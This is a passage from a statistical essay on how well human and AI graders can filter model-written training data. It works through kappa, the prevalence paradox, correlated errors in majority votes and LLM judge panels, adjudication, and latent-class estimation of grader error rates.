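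The acceptance rate helps, but together with kappa it gives a developer only two numbers from which to work out three unknowns, *p*, *s* and *f*. An acceptance rate of 76% and a kappa of 0.43 fit the graders in the middle row if 80% of items are right, but they also fit graders with an *f* of 0.09 if 85% are right, and graders with an *f* of 0.42 if only 60% are. To distinguish these cases, the developer would need to know the model's error share first, or get more graders or some items with known answers.

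### The prevalence paradox

Kappa also changes when the graders don't. The next table keeps *s* at 0.90 and *f* at 0.20 while the model improves.

| Right items | Accepted | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 75% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 76% | 79% | 0.43 |
| 95% | 87% | 81% | 0.20 |
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 0.05 |

When one category is much more common than the other, percent agreement can be high while kappa is close to zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti called this a paradox in 1990, and it is now usually known as the prevalence paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both said yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and their kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the data into 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa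 to 0.77.

Kappa falls even for very good graders when the condition they are checking for is rare. In Kraemer's example, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, which she thought few medical procedures could beat. When only 5% of patients have the condition, kappa is 0.448.

The fall happens because, when 950 of 1,000 items are right, each grader in the table mistakenly rejects 95 right items and correctly rejects only 40 wrong ones. The mistaken rejections are scattered, so the two graders mostly reject different items. Artstein and Poesio defend kappa on this point, arguing that the real test is whether graders agree on the rare category, since they can get high agreement by choosing a very common category every time.

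That is a fair test of whether people can tell two categories apart, but a model trains only on the accepted items. In this example, each grader accepts 865 items, of which 10 (1.2%) are wrong. A kappa of 0.20 would look alarming on a data sheet, even though the training data would have a lower error rate than at any earlier stage in the table.

As models improve, the paradox gets worse and can hide the fact that graders are missing a larger share of mistakes. Suppose a model goes from 80% right to 95% right, but its remaining mistakes are harder to see, so *f* rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Kappa then falls from 0.43 to 0.07. It would also fall to 0.07 if the graders' error rates stayed the same and the model became right about 98.5% of the time. A developer who sees only kappa can't tell which of these happened, and one who has read about the paradox might wrongly dismiss the drop as harmless.

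Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, advise measuring reliability in a population similar to the one where people will use the measurement. By that advice, a kappa from the first generation is weak evidence of reliability in the fifth. A developer could have graders repeat one fixed batch in every round, which would keep *p* constant and make the kappas comparable, but that batch would not contain the new, subtler mistakes of later generations.

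The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that every wrong item is equally hard to catch. Uebersax points out in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* that many criticisms of kappa depend on one specific model of how people decide. If some items are much harder than others, kappa may respond differently to a change in the share of wrong items.

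### Does AC1 solve the problem?

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, presents AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. For two categories, AC1 replaces the usual chance term with 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of people that the raters put in one category. This gives an AC1 of 0.94 for the same ratings.

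However, both raters put 118 people in the positive category, but they never put the same person in the negative category. Graders with this pattern would never have rejected the same item, so the data would provide no evidence that they can recognise an error.

AC1 is even more inflated for graders who don't read the items. If two graders each approve a random 95% of items, they agree on 90.5%, the chance term is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and AC1 is 0.90. Gwet assumes that people who guess choose either category with equal probability, and these graders don't. But a tired or hurried grader might approve nearly everything without reading it, and *J* is then zero. For accept-or-reject grading, kappa is safer because it errs toward scores that are too low.

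### Hidden guesses

Agreement between two graders gives a lower limit on their average error rate. If an item is either right or wrong and the graders disagree about it, exactly one of them has made a mistake. The two graders in the first table disagree on 20.8% of items, so their average error rate must be at least 10.4%. The true figure is 12%. Agreement gives no matching upper limit, because both graders may be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

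Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, try to estimate one thing that agreement hides, which is how many items annotators agree on only by chance. They divide items into easy ones, on which everyone agrees, and hard ones, on which everyone in effect flips a coin. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items, use two labels equally often and disagree on 100 items, which gives a kappa of 0.8. Two coin flips match half the time, so the annotators should have agreed by chance on about another 100 hard items. That is 11% of the 900 agreed items, and at 95% confidence it could be as much as 13.8%.

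We can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the agreed items are lucky guesses only if the two annotators disagree on no more than 33 items, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93. Five annotators can reach the same standard with a kappa of about 0.64. If all five guessed at random between two labels, they would all agree on only about one item in 16, so few of the 660 items on which they all agree are likely to be guesses. A dataset with a mediocre kappa can contain a large, clean subset, although the developer in this case would have to discard a third of the items.

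If two annotators flip coins to label a hard item that has a right answer, they will still be right about half the time when they agree. The more serious limitation is that the method treats every reliable agreement as trustworthy. When both annotators hold the same misconception, their shared mistakes look the same as agreement on easy items.

### Perfect agreement on wrong answers

Suppose two doctors grade 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong. Half of the wrong answers repeat outdated advice that both doctors learned in training. The doctors accept these 100 answers, reject the other 100 wrong ones and accept every right one. They agree on every answer, so their kappa is 1, but they have accepted half of the wrong answers.

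Two graders can agree perfectly without knowing anything about the subject. If both accept long answers and reject short ones, their kappa is 1, even when length has nothing to do with correctness and their *J* is therefore zero.

Partial overlap also inflates kappa. If the graders' mistakes on right items are independent but their false acceptances overlap, the formula becomes

kappa = [*p*(1 − *p*)*J*² + (1 − *p*)*c*] / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

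Here *c* is the covariance of the two graders' verdicts on wrong items. It is zero if the verdicts are independent and *f*(1 − *f*) if the graders accept exactly the same wrong items. If 80% of items are right, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.50, independent graders have a kappa of 0.17. If both graders accept the same half of the wrong items, kappa rises to 0.51, which is higher than the 0.43 for independent graders who each accept only a fifth of the wrong items.

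Common ways of raising agreement can create such overlap. Artstein and Poesio list practices that make agreement figures unusable as a test of written instructions, such as letting annotators discuss their judgments and using long-term collaborators who know the project's purpose. A training session may make graders more accurate, but if the trainer is wrong about something, the graders will learn the same mistake and kappa will rise.

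Agreement between people is more convincing when they tend to make different mistakes. Artstein and Poesio compare an optimistic stock analyst, who usually recommends buying, with a pessimistic one, who usually recommends selling. They often disagree, but when both say "buy", there is more reason to believe them than if two optimists had said it. By the same reasoning, acceptance by both a lenient and a strict grader, or by doctors trained in different decades, is stronger evidence than acceptance by two close colleagues.

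### Do graders agree with themselves?

A developer can also send some items back to the same grader later, without marking them as repeats, and compare the two verdicts. This helps detect carelessness, because careless graders will contradict some of their earlier verdicts. It usually misses errors that come from a mistaken belief, since the grader will tend to repeat them, and those errors are more harmful in training.

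If two graders agree with each other on 79% of items, and each gives the same verdict on only 79% when grading them again, careless slips could explain all the disagreement between them. If each instead repeats 98% of their own verdicts, they must apply different standards or hold different beliefs about the facts, so asking them to concentrate harder would not help much.

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when they judge an item twice. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported this. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how much time passed between the two judgements. In most of the others, annotators judged the items again in the same session, when they might have remembered their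 answers.

Two of the papers compared different intervals between annotation rounds, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman describe something similar in their own work on metaphors, where annotators who returned to a text after four to eight weeks withdrew some of their earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues chose an interval of two weeks for their planned experiments.

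Abercrombie and colleagues also suggest reading the two kinds of agreement together. Annotators who are consistent with themselves but disagree with one another may have different, equally valid views. If they disagree both with themselves and with one another, the items may be ambiguous or the work careless. Abercrombie and colleagues take high agreement of both kinds to mean that the task is straightforward and the quality good. But the two doctors with the same outdated training would also show high agreement of both kinds, since each would approve the old advice every time it came back.

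## Panels, majority votes and adjudication

A developer who cannot find better graders can have more graders read each item, as Ding and colleagues did for SafeMed-R1. The extra opinions help less if the graders make the same mistakes.

### Three graders with independent errors

Suppose three graders each accept a right item with probability *s* = 0.90 and a wrong item with probability *f* = 0.20, and their errors are conditionally independent. Under majority vote, a wrong item passes when at least two graders accept it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 0.10. If all three must accept, the probability is 0.2³, or 0.008. A right item passes with a probability of about 0.97 under majority vote and 0.73 if all three must accept. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, 200 of which are wrong.

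| Rule | *s* | *f* | Items accepted | Wrong among accepted | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.90 | 0.20 | 760 | 5.3% | 1,000 |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.10 | 798 | 2.6% | 2,208 |
| All three accept | 0.73 | 0.008 | 585 | 0.3% | 2,416 |

The last column assumes that graders skip any reading that can't change the outcome. Under the majority rule, the third grader reads only the 208 items on which the first two disagree. Under the unanimity rule, nobody reads an item again once someone has rejected it.

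A majority vote improves both rates. Unanimity makes the data much purer but rejects more than a quarter of the correct items. To get 760 accepted items, a developer would need about 2,100 verdicts with majority voting and 3,140 with unanimity, so unanimity takes about 50% more verdicts and leaves about a tenth as many errors.

Requiring unanimity can also make the data less varied, because any one grader can veto an item. Suppose each grader independently accepts half of the correct answers that take an unusual approach. A majority vote of three graders passes half of those answers, but a unanimous vote passes one in eight.

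### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result on majority votes in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

Graders must meet the first condition separately for right and wrong items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes the same point about judges, who must be right more often than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For graders, *s* must be above one half and *f* below it, which is stricter than requiring a positive *J*. With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.6, *J* is 0.3, but a majority vote of eleven such graders would accept 75% of wrong items. Requiring unanimity still helps, because each additional grader multiplies the odds that an accepted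 item is wrong by *f*/*s*.

Independence is harder to achieve, because even when people vote in secret and can't influence one another, their votes can have common causes, such as shared evidence or training. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. If that evidence would mislead even an ideal juror, adding jurors doesn't help. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

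If a model-written answer cites a convincing study that doesn't exist, and nobody looks the study up, a hundred graders reading that answer may be no more likely to catch the error than one.

### When some errors fool everyone

Suppose every grader accepts the same one in ten wrong items, and each grader's average *f* is still 0.20. Each grader must then accept one in nine of the other wrong items. The probability that three graders all accept a wrong item is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.10, instead of 0.008. Adding more graders cannot lower this probability below 0.10.

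The next table assumes that mistakes on right items are still independent and that the carry-over factor *a* is 2.

| Rule | *s* | *f*, independent | *f*, shared errors | *R*, independent | *R*, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Majority of three | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| All three accept | 0.73 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
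| All ten accept | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

When graders make the same errors, requiring unanimity is no better than a majority vote, and it accepts far fewer items. Ten graders who must all agree do worse than a single grader, because they reject more correct items while the shared errors still pass.

The average *R* hides the shared errors, just as it hides a single grader's blind spot. Shared errors have an *f* of 1, so their own *R* is *a*/*s*. If *a* is 0.8, their *R* is 0.89 with one grader, and they slowly die out, but it rises to 1.10 with a unanimous panel of three, and they grow. A stricter panel can therefore cause these errors to compound.

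### The effective number of votes

One way to describe this overlap is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between two graders' errors. If *r* is 0, the panel is worth *n* votes, and if *r* is 1, it is worth one. The formula comes from survey sampling. In the example above, *r* is 0.44 among wrong items, so three graders are worth 1.6 votes, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r*, or 2.25 votes.

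The formula is only a rough guide to a panel's accuracy because, as *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out, correlations between pairs of voters do not determine how often a majority of three is right. In that paper's own test, though, the formula correctly indicated that the panel would do worse than independent voters. The errors of three language models predicting stocks had a correlation of 0.96, so the formula counts them as 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from three independent voters.

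In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine leading model judges were worth about two independent votes. The models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

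The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models' votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

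Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test in which models chose the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same source of human labels and found that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this formula. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling online products, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts. That panel still outperformed each of its members, so two or three effective votes can be useful.

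### Do people share as many errors?

Kohli also drew ten human labels for each item and estimated that they were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. For nine people, to match the nine models, the formula gives about 3.9 to 5.5, roughly twice the models' figure. But the comparison favours people. The majority of the same people defined the right answer, so a misconception held by most of them would count as correct. They also weren't experts with the same professional training.

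*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, a medical study by Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), allows a rough check against a different group's judgement. Three ophthalmologists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists separately graded the photographs and discussed their disagreements, and their consensus served as the right answer for 1,813 usable images. Missing the disease corresponds to accepting a wrong item, and a false alarm to rejecting a right one.

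| | Each ophthalmologist | Majority | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease missed | 24–25% | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| False alarms | 0.9–2.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The last column is calculated from the individual rates. It suggests that the ophthalmologists missed disease almost independently but shared most of their false alarms. A likely reason is that dust and lens flaws can look like signs of disease to anyone. In 33 of the 39 disagreements about such marks, the ophthalmologists' majority had given the more severe grade.

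Human graders can therefore make one kind of error nearly independently but tend to make another kind on the same items. A single figure for the effective number of votes would hide this difference. In synthetic text, graders are more likely to be misled by a fluent argument for a wrong answer than by a speck that looks like a fault, so they might share false acceptances rather than false rejections.

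### Voting, discussion or a senior tie-breaker

In Krause and colleagues' study, individual retina specialists missed 18% to 26% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. Taking their majority vote reduced this to 11.9%, and the specialists found those remaining cases only by discussing the images they had disagreed on.

The 11.9% measures how far their vote differed from their own later consensus, not from an independent test. Some of the difference came from agreeing on definitions that the official grades left open to interpretation. Graders of model answers could benefit from the same process, but they would be choosing a standard as well as finding errors.

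Discussion takes a lot of expert time. Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for only about 0.22% of their development images, which they used to choose the settings of a model trained on the rest. The new model was better than its predecessor, but it also had more training data and sharper images, so it is unclear how much the adjudicated grades helped.

Medical researchers have not settled whether expert panels should decide as a group or have their individual verdicts combined. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies in which experts decided who had a disease. Most panels had two or three members. In 51 studies the panel decided as a group, and in 17 the researchers combined individual verdicts. Only 29 studies reported anything about how they handled disagreements. Bertens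 and colleagues found 17 combinations of procedures and concluded that choosing between the two methods would take more research.

In a third arrangement, two graders work separately and a senior expert reviews only the items they disagree on, which saves expert time. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* describes this design, with two optometrists and a senior eye specialist. With the graders from the first table and a senior who has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, the combined rates are *s* = 0.98 and *f* = 0.06. These rates are better than those from a majority vote of three ordinary graders, for the same number of verdicts.

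On ambiguous items, though, a senior expert may only add another opinion. *AcuityBench* (2026) contains medical cases to be judged by how urgently the patient needs care. On the 20 most ambiguous cases, a reviewing physician agreed with the expert panel's middle answer only six times. A developer filtering training data may find it simpler to drop such items. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, warn that forcing panels into yes-or-no decisions ignores real uncertainty and can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. An "unsure" option would avoid this, and the developer could replace items marked unsure with new ones.

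### Mistakes that nobody adjudicates

A senior expert who only breaks ties between two graders, even a perfect one, cannot correct a wrong item that both graders accept. If each grader accepts 20% of wrong items (*f* = 0.20) and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of wrong items, so a perfect tie-breaker lowers *f* to 0.04. If each grader's *f* is still 0.20 but one wrong item in ten looks correct to both, and their other errors are independent, both accept 11%, and the tie-breaker cannot lower *f* below 0.11.

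This gap is common in published work. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed disagreements between two annotators, but the researchers used agreed answers without review. Krause and colleagues' specialists likewise discussed only the images they had disagreed on. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared an algorithm with human graders. When the two agreed on an image that no one had adjudicated, the researchers treated the shared grade as correct, so a mistake both made counted as a success for both.

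Agreement with an adjudicated answer can therefore be misleading. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians judged whether answers from recent models met a list of criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria that were worded the same for both. Further reviewers settled the disagreements. The two physicians' agreement with the final verdicts was 0.858 and 0.898, on a measure close to percent agreement in this case.

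Most of the improvement from 75.6% to those scores is automatic. Both physicians get full credit for every verdict they share, and whenever they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must match the final verdict. Their average score would therefore be 0.756 plus half of 0.244, or 0.878, even if the reviewers had settled every disagreement by tossing a coin. The two reported scores average exactly 0.878.

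The remedy is to send the senior expert some of the items on which the graders agree too. In the example with shared errors, two graders would both accept about 670 of 1,000 items, and 22 of those would be wrong. A random sample of 200 of these accepted items would contain six or seven errors on average, enough to reveal the problem if the senior expert can recognise them.

### Deference

Discussion can also reduce several opinions to one. Suppose a senior doctor has an *f* of 0.10 and two junior colleagues always defer to that doctor. The panel's *f* is then also 0.10, about the same as a majority vote of three independent graders who each have an *f* of 0.20. If the senior doctor is no better than the others, the panel is no more reliable than a single member working alone.

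Researchers sometimes guard against this by hiding panel members' verdicts from one another. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians diagnosed each patient without seeing one another's labels, and the majority decided. The stated reason was to prevent group pressure and the influence of dominant personalities. Bertens and colleagues, however, write that members' influence on one another may help or harm. It can help because a senior member may know something the others don't.

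*Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compares two ways of checking annotations of aerial or satellite images, a related task, though it does not test seniority. In one, annotators marked objects independently and the majority decided; in the other, one annotator went first and others checked the work in turn. Independent voting reduced false positives by 3% when people had to find objects and by 12% when they had to outline them, but made no difference to how many objects they missed. A checker may be inclined to leave an existing mark alone, while an object that is hard to see is easy to miss under either arrangement.

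A compromise is to collect independent verdicts first and then hold a discussion, as Krause and colleagues did. A developer who keeps the verdicts from before and after the discussion can check whether the group usually moves towards its most senior member.

### Making errors less alike

Choosing the most accurate graders does not always produce the best panel. Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate model judges and replaced at most two members, all ranked in the top six, with judges ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. Finding these better panels required knowing the correct answers.

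*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a similar pattern. On one test of choosing the better answer, leading models were more accurate than weaker ones but shared more of their remaining errors. Combining the two groups added independent evidence but did not always give the most accurate majority vote. The human equivalent might be a panel of a specialist, a pharmacist and a general practitioner instead of three specialists from one hospital. These studies did not test whether combining different groups works as well with people.

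Giving graders different information should help too. In Dietrich and List's terms, a second juror adds much more by examining a new piece of evidence than by rereading the old one. One grader could check an answer against a textbook, another could look up its citations, and a third could work out the answer without seeing the model's. Each might then catch an error that can't be seen from the answer alone.

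It may also help to hide the model's reasoning at first. Bertens and colleagues warn that a panel that sees the result of the test under study may give it too much weight. In two of the studies they reviewed, panels made a diagnosis before seeing the result and again afterwards. Graders could similarly record their own answer to a question before reading the model's explanation. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians graded model answers without knowing which model had written them or what an automatic judge had decided. This prevents two sources of shared bias, although the physicians still read the same answers.

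### Graders who consult the same AI tool

Graders may also ask an AI model for help, which gives their errors another common cause. Suppose each of three graders copies the same assistant's verdict on an independently chosen random half of the items, and the assistant's *f* is also 0.20. Each grader is as accurate as before, but the probability that all three accept a wrong item rises from 0.008 to 0.044.

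A better assistant, with an *f* of 0.05, would lower each grader's *f* to 0.125 and that of a majority vote from 0.10 to 0.06. But the *f* of a unanimous panel would still rise slightly, to 0.012, because a wrong item that the assistant passes is now much more likely to pass all three graders.

Using assistants from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Kohli's three most closely correlated pairs also came from different companies. These figures describe models working alone, and people who consult them may reject some of their advice. The overlap would probably be worst if the assistant were the model that wrote the items, since it would tend to approve its own mistakes. Graders who record a verdict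 before consulting the assistant would at least preserve their independent judgement, and the developer could count how often they then switched to the assistant's verdict.

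## Estimating grader error rates with and without an answer key

Verdicts from three graders, but not from two, are enough to work out *s* and *f* without an answer key, provided the graders' mistakes are conditionally independent.

The usual tool for estimating grader error rates without an answer key is a latent-class model. It assumes that each item belongs to one of two hidden classes, right and wrong, and finds the class sizes and error rates that make the observed verdicts most likely. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the best-known version, for errors in patient records, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In a standard example, included in R-universe's *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Rating Data*, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery. Toloka, a data-labelling company, offers software that applies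 the same model to data labellers.

### The algorithm on a small table

Suppose three graders, each with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20, read the same 1,000 items. Of these items, 800 are right, but the developer sees only the first two columns of this table.

| Graders who accept | Items | First guess: chance of being right | Revised chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 585 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 214 | 100% | 93% |
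| 1 | 98 | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 103 | 0% | 0.5% |

The algorithm starts with a rough guess and improves it in rounds.

1. Treat the majority verdict as the truth. That makes 799 items right and 201 wrong.
2. Estimate the graders' rates from that guess. The 799 "right" items received 2,183 acceptances out of 2,397 verdicts, so *s* is about 0.91. The 201 "wrong" items received 98 out of 603, so *f* is about 0.16.
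3. Use those rates to revise each item's chance of being right. For an item that two graders accept and one rejects, compare 0.799 × 0.911² × 0.089 = 0.059 if it is right with 0.201 × 0.163² × 0.837 = 0.0045 if it is wrong. The item is right with a probability of 0.059/0.0635, or 93%.
4. Estimate the rates again, counting each such item as 0.93 of a right item and 0.07 of a wrong one. This gives an *s* of 0.90 and an *f* of 0.19.

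Repeating the last two steps brings the estimates to *s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.20 and 80% right. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". It normally estimates each grader's rates separately, but here all three have the same pattern of verdicts.

### Counting the unknowns

Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of right items, *p*, and an *s* and an *f* for each grader. With two graders, there are only three independent shares for five unknowns.

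The solution uses the tendency of verdicts to go together. Let *c*₁₂ be the covariance of the first two graders' verdicts, which is the share of items both accept minus the share they would both accept if their verdicts were unrelated. Let *T* be the average product of all three graders' deviations from their own acceptance rates. If their mistakes are conditionally independent,

*c*₁₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*₁*J*₂

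*T* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)*J*₁*J*₂*J*₃

In the example, each covariance is 0.0784 and *T* is −0.0329. Dividing *T*² by the product of the three covariances removes every *J* and leaves (1 − 2*p*)²/[*p*(1 − *p*)] = 2.25. The two solutions are *p* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, and the negative *T* points to 0.8 if the graders are better than chance. Each grader's *J* then follows from

*J*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / [*p*(1 − *p*)*c*₂₃]

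The assumption that graders are better than chance is essential. If 80% of items were right and graders accepted 90% of right items and 20% of wrong ones, the verdicts would look the same as if only 20% of items were right and graders accepted 20% of right items and 90% of wrong ones.

### Two graders and two batches

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two graders can be enough if they grade two batches with different shares of correct items. Each batch supplies three numbers, six in total. If each grader's error rates are the same in both batches, there are also six unknowns: the share of correct items in each batch, and each grader's *s* and *f*.

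Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The match is encouraging, but those patients came from the same sanatorium study. The two tests were also similar, whereas Hui and Walter's own example of tests with independent errors was an X-ray and a blood test.

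Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates can be very imprecise. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes estimates from 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, where the judge and the jury were the two graders and the two crimes were the two batches. The estimated chance that the judge would find an innocent defendant guilty was zero, with a standard error of 0.399.

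The two batches could come from successive generations of a model. Suppose two graders with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20 check a batch from the first generation that is 80% right and a batch from the second that is 95% right. With enough items, Hui and Walter's method recovers all of these numbers.

The method fails if the second generation's errors are harder to see. Suppose *f* rises to 0.50 there while everything else stays the same. The method still solves for a single *f* and gets 0.16. It also estimates the second generation's error share at 1.4%, when the true share is 5%. The developer would conclude that the model had improved much more than it had, and that the graders were better than they had ever been.

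The method also needs the share of correct items to change between generations. If the loop has settled at a steady share of errors, successive generations give the same three numbers, which are too few to estimate five unknowns.

### When the graders make the same mistakes

Suppose 20% of items are wrong and every grader accepts the same quarter of the wrong items. The graders independently accept each of the other wrong items with probability 0.10 and each right item with probability 0.90. Each grader's true *f* is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 0.325. With three graders and many items, the latent-class model gives the estimates in the last column. The bottom row assumes a carry-over factor *a* of 2.

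| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong items | 20% | 15% |
| *s* | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| *f* | 0.325 | 0.10 |
| Wrong among items one grader accepts | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| *R* | 0.72 | 0.23 |

The estimates are too optimistic because the model counts a wrong item as right when all three graders accept it. The verdicts on such an item are the same as those on a right item that all three accept. The model fits seven unknowns to seven numbers, so even the wrong estimates fit the data perfectly, and checking the fit can't reveal the problem. These shared mistakes have an *R* of 2/0.9, or about 2.2, so they would more than double in each generation while they are rare.

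If only two of the three graders share mistakes, the estimates can be wrong in a way that makes equally accurate graders look different. Suppose a quarter of the wrong items fool the first two graders, as before, and the third accepts any wrong item independently with a probability of 0.325. All three graders then have a *J* of 0.575. But the shared mistakes raise *c*₁₂, which is in the numerator of the formulas for *J*₁ and *J*₂ and the denominator of the formula for *J*₃. The estimates are 0.84 for each of the first two graders and 0.53 for the third. A developer who dropped the grader with the lowest estimate would lose the only one whose mistakes are independent of the others'.

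Spencer builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax to explain why latent-class estimates tend to understate graders' error rates. The model sorts items into a class that graders usually accept and one they usually reject. If the first class includes some wrong items, the true *f* is an average of the acceptance rates in the two classes. It must therefore be higher than the rate in the second class, which the model treats as *f*. The same reasoning applies to false rejections. The result holds when the two classes account for all the patterns in the verdicts and the estimated *J* isn't negative.

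Comparisons with real answer keys show that latent-class estimates of error rates, which are made without a key, can be far too low. Spencer cites data from Pepe and Janes's *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) on 666 people who took three hearing tests. The first test gave false alarms for 40.1% of people without a hearing impairment, but the latent-class estimate was 12.9%. In another study, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions and compared the answers with official records. On the first question, 26.2% of those who had received a D or an F denied it. The latent-class estimate was only 2.1%, probably because people who concealed a bad grade once tended to do so again.

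### Allowing for dependence

Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1985, when, Spencer notes, Vacek added a term for dependence between pairs of tests. Estimating such terms uses up information needed to estimate the error rates. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests*, say that standard methods then require at least four tests. With fewer, they propose a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the unknowns.

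The developer must also choose the right form of dependence, because a few items that fool everyone produce a different pattern from a gradual increase in difficulty. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates, and that with few tests it may not be possible to tell from the data which choice is right.

Dependence between graders' errors isn't always a serious problem. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) examined cases in which a third factor, such as the severity of a disease, affects two tests, and found that ignoring this factor generally caused little bias, even when its effect was moderate. But an error that every grader accepts is an extreme case of dependence.

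Without any assumption about dependence, graders' verdicts alone are consistent with any share of right items from 0% to 100%, because the verdicts could be unrelated to the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for panels of AI models, and the argument applies equally to people.

Outside evidence about the graders narrows the range. If *q* is the share of items a grader accepts, *s* is at least *s*min and *f* is at most *f*max, then

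(*q* − *f*max)/(1 − *f*max) ≤ *p* ≤ *q*/*s*min

If a grader accepts 76% of items, and *s* is known to be at least 0.85 and *f* at most 0.25, then between 68% and 89% of the items are right. This range is wide, but it holds however much the graders' mistakes overlap.

### Tests on AI graders

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested latent-class models on AI graders whose true error rates they could calculate from human labels. Seven AI models judged 250 answers from Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench test, ten times each under three sets of instructions. Counting the easier and harder parts of the test separately for each model and set of instructions gave 42 settings.

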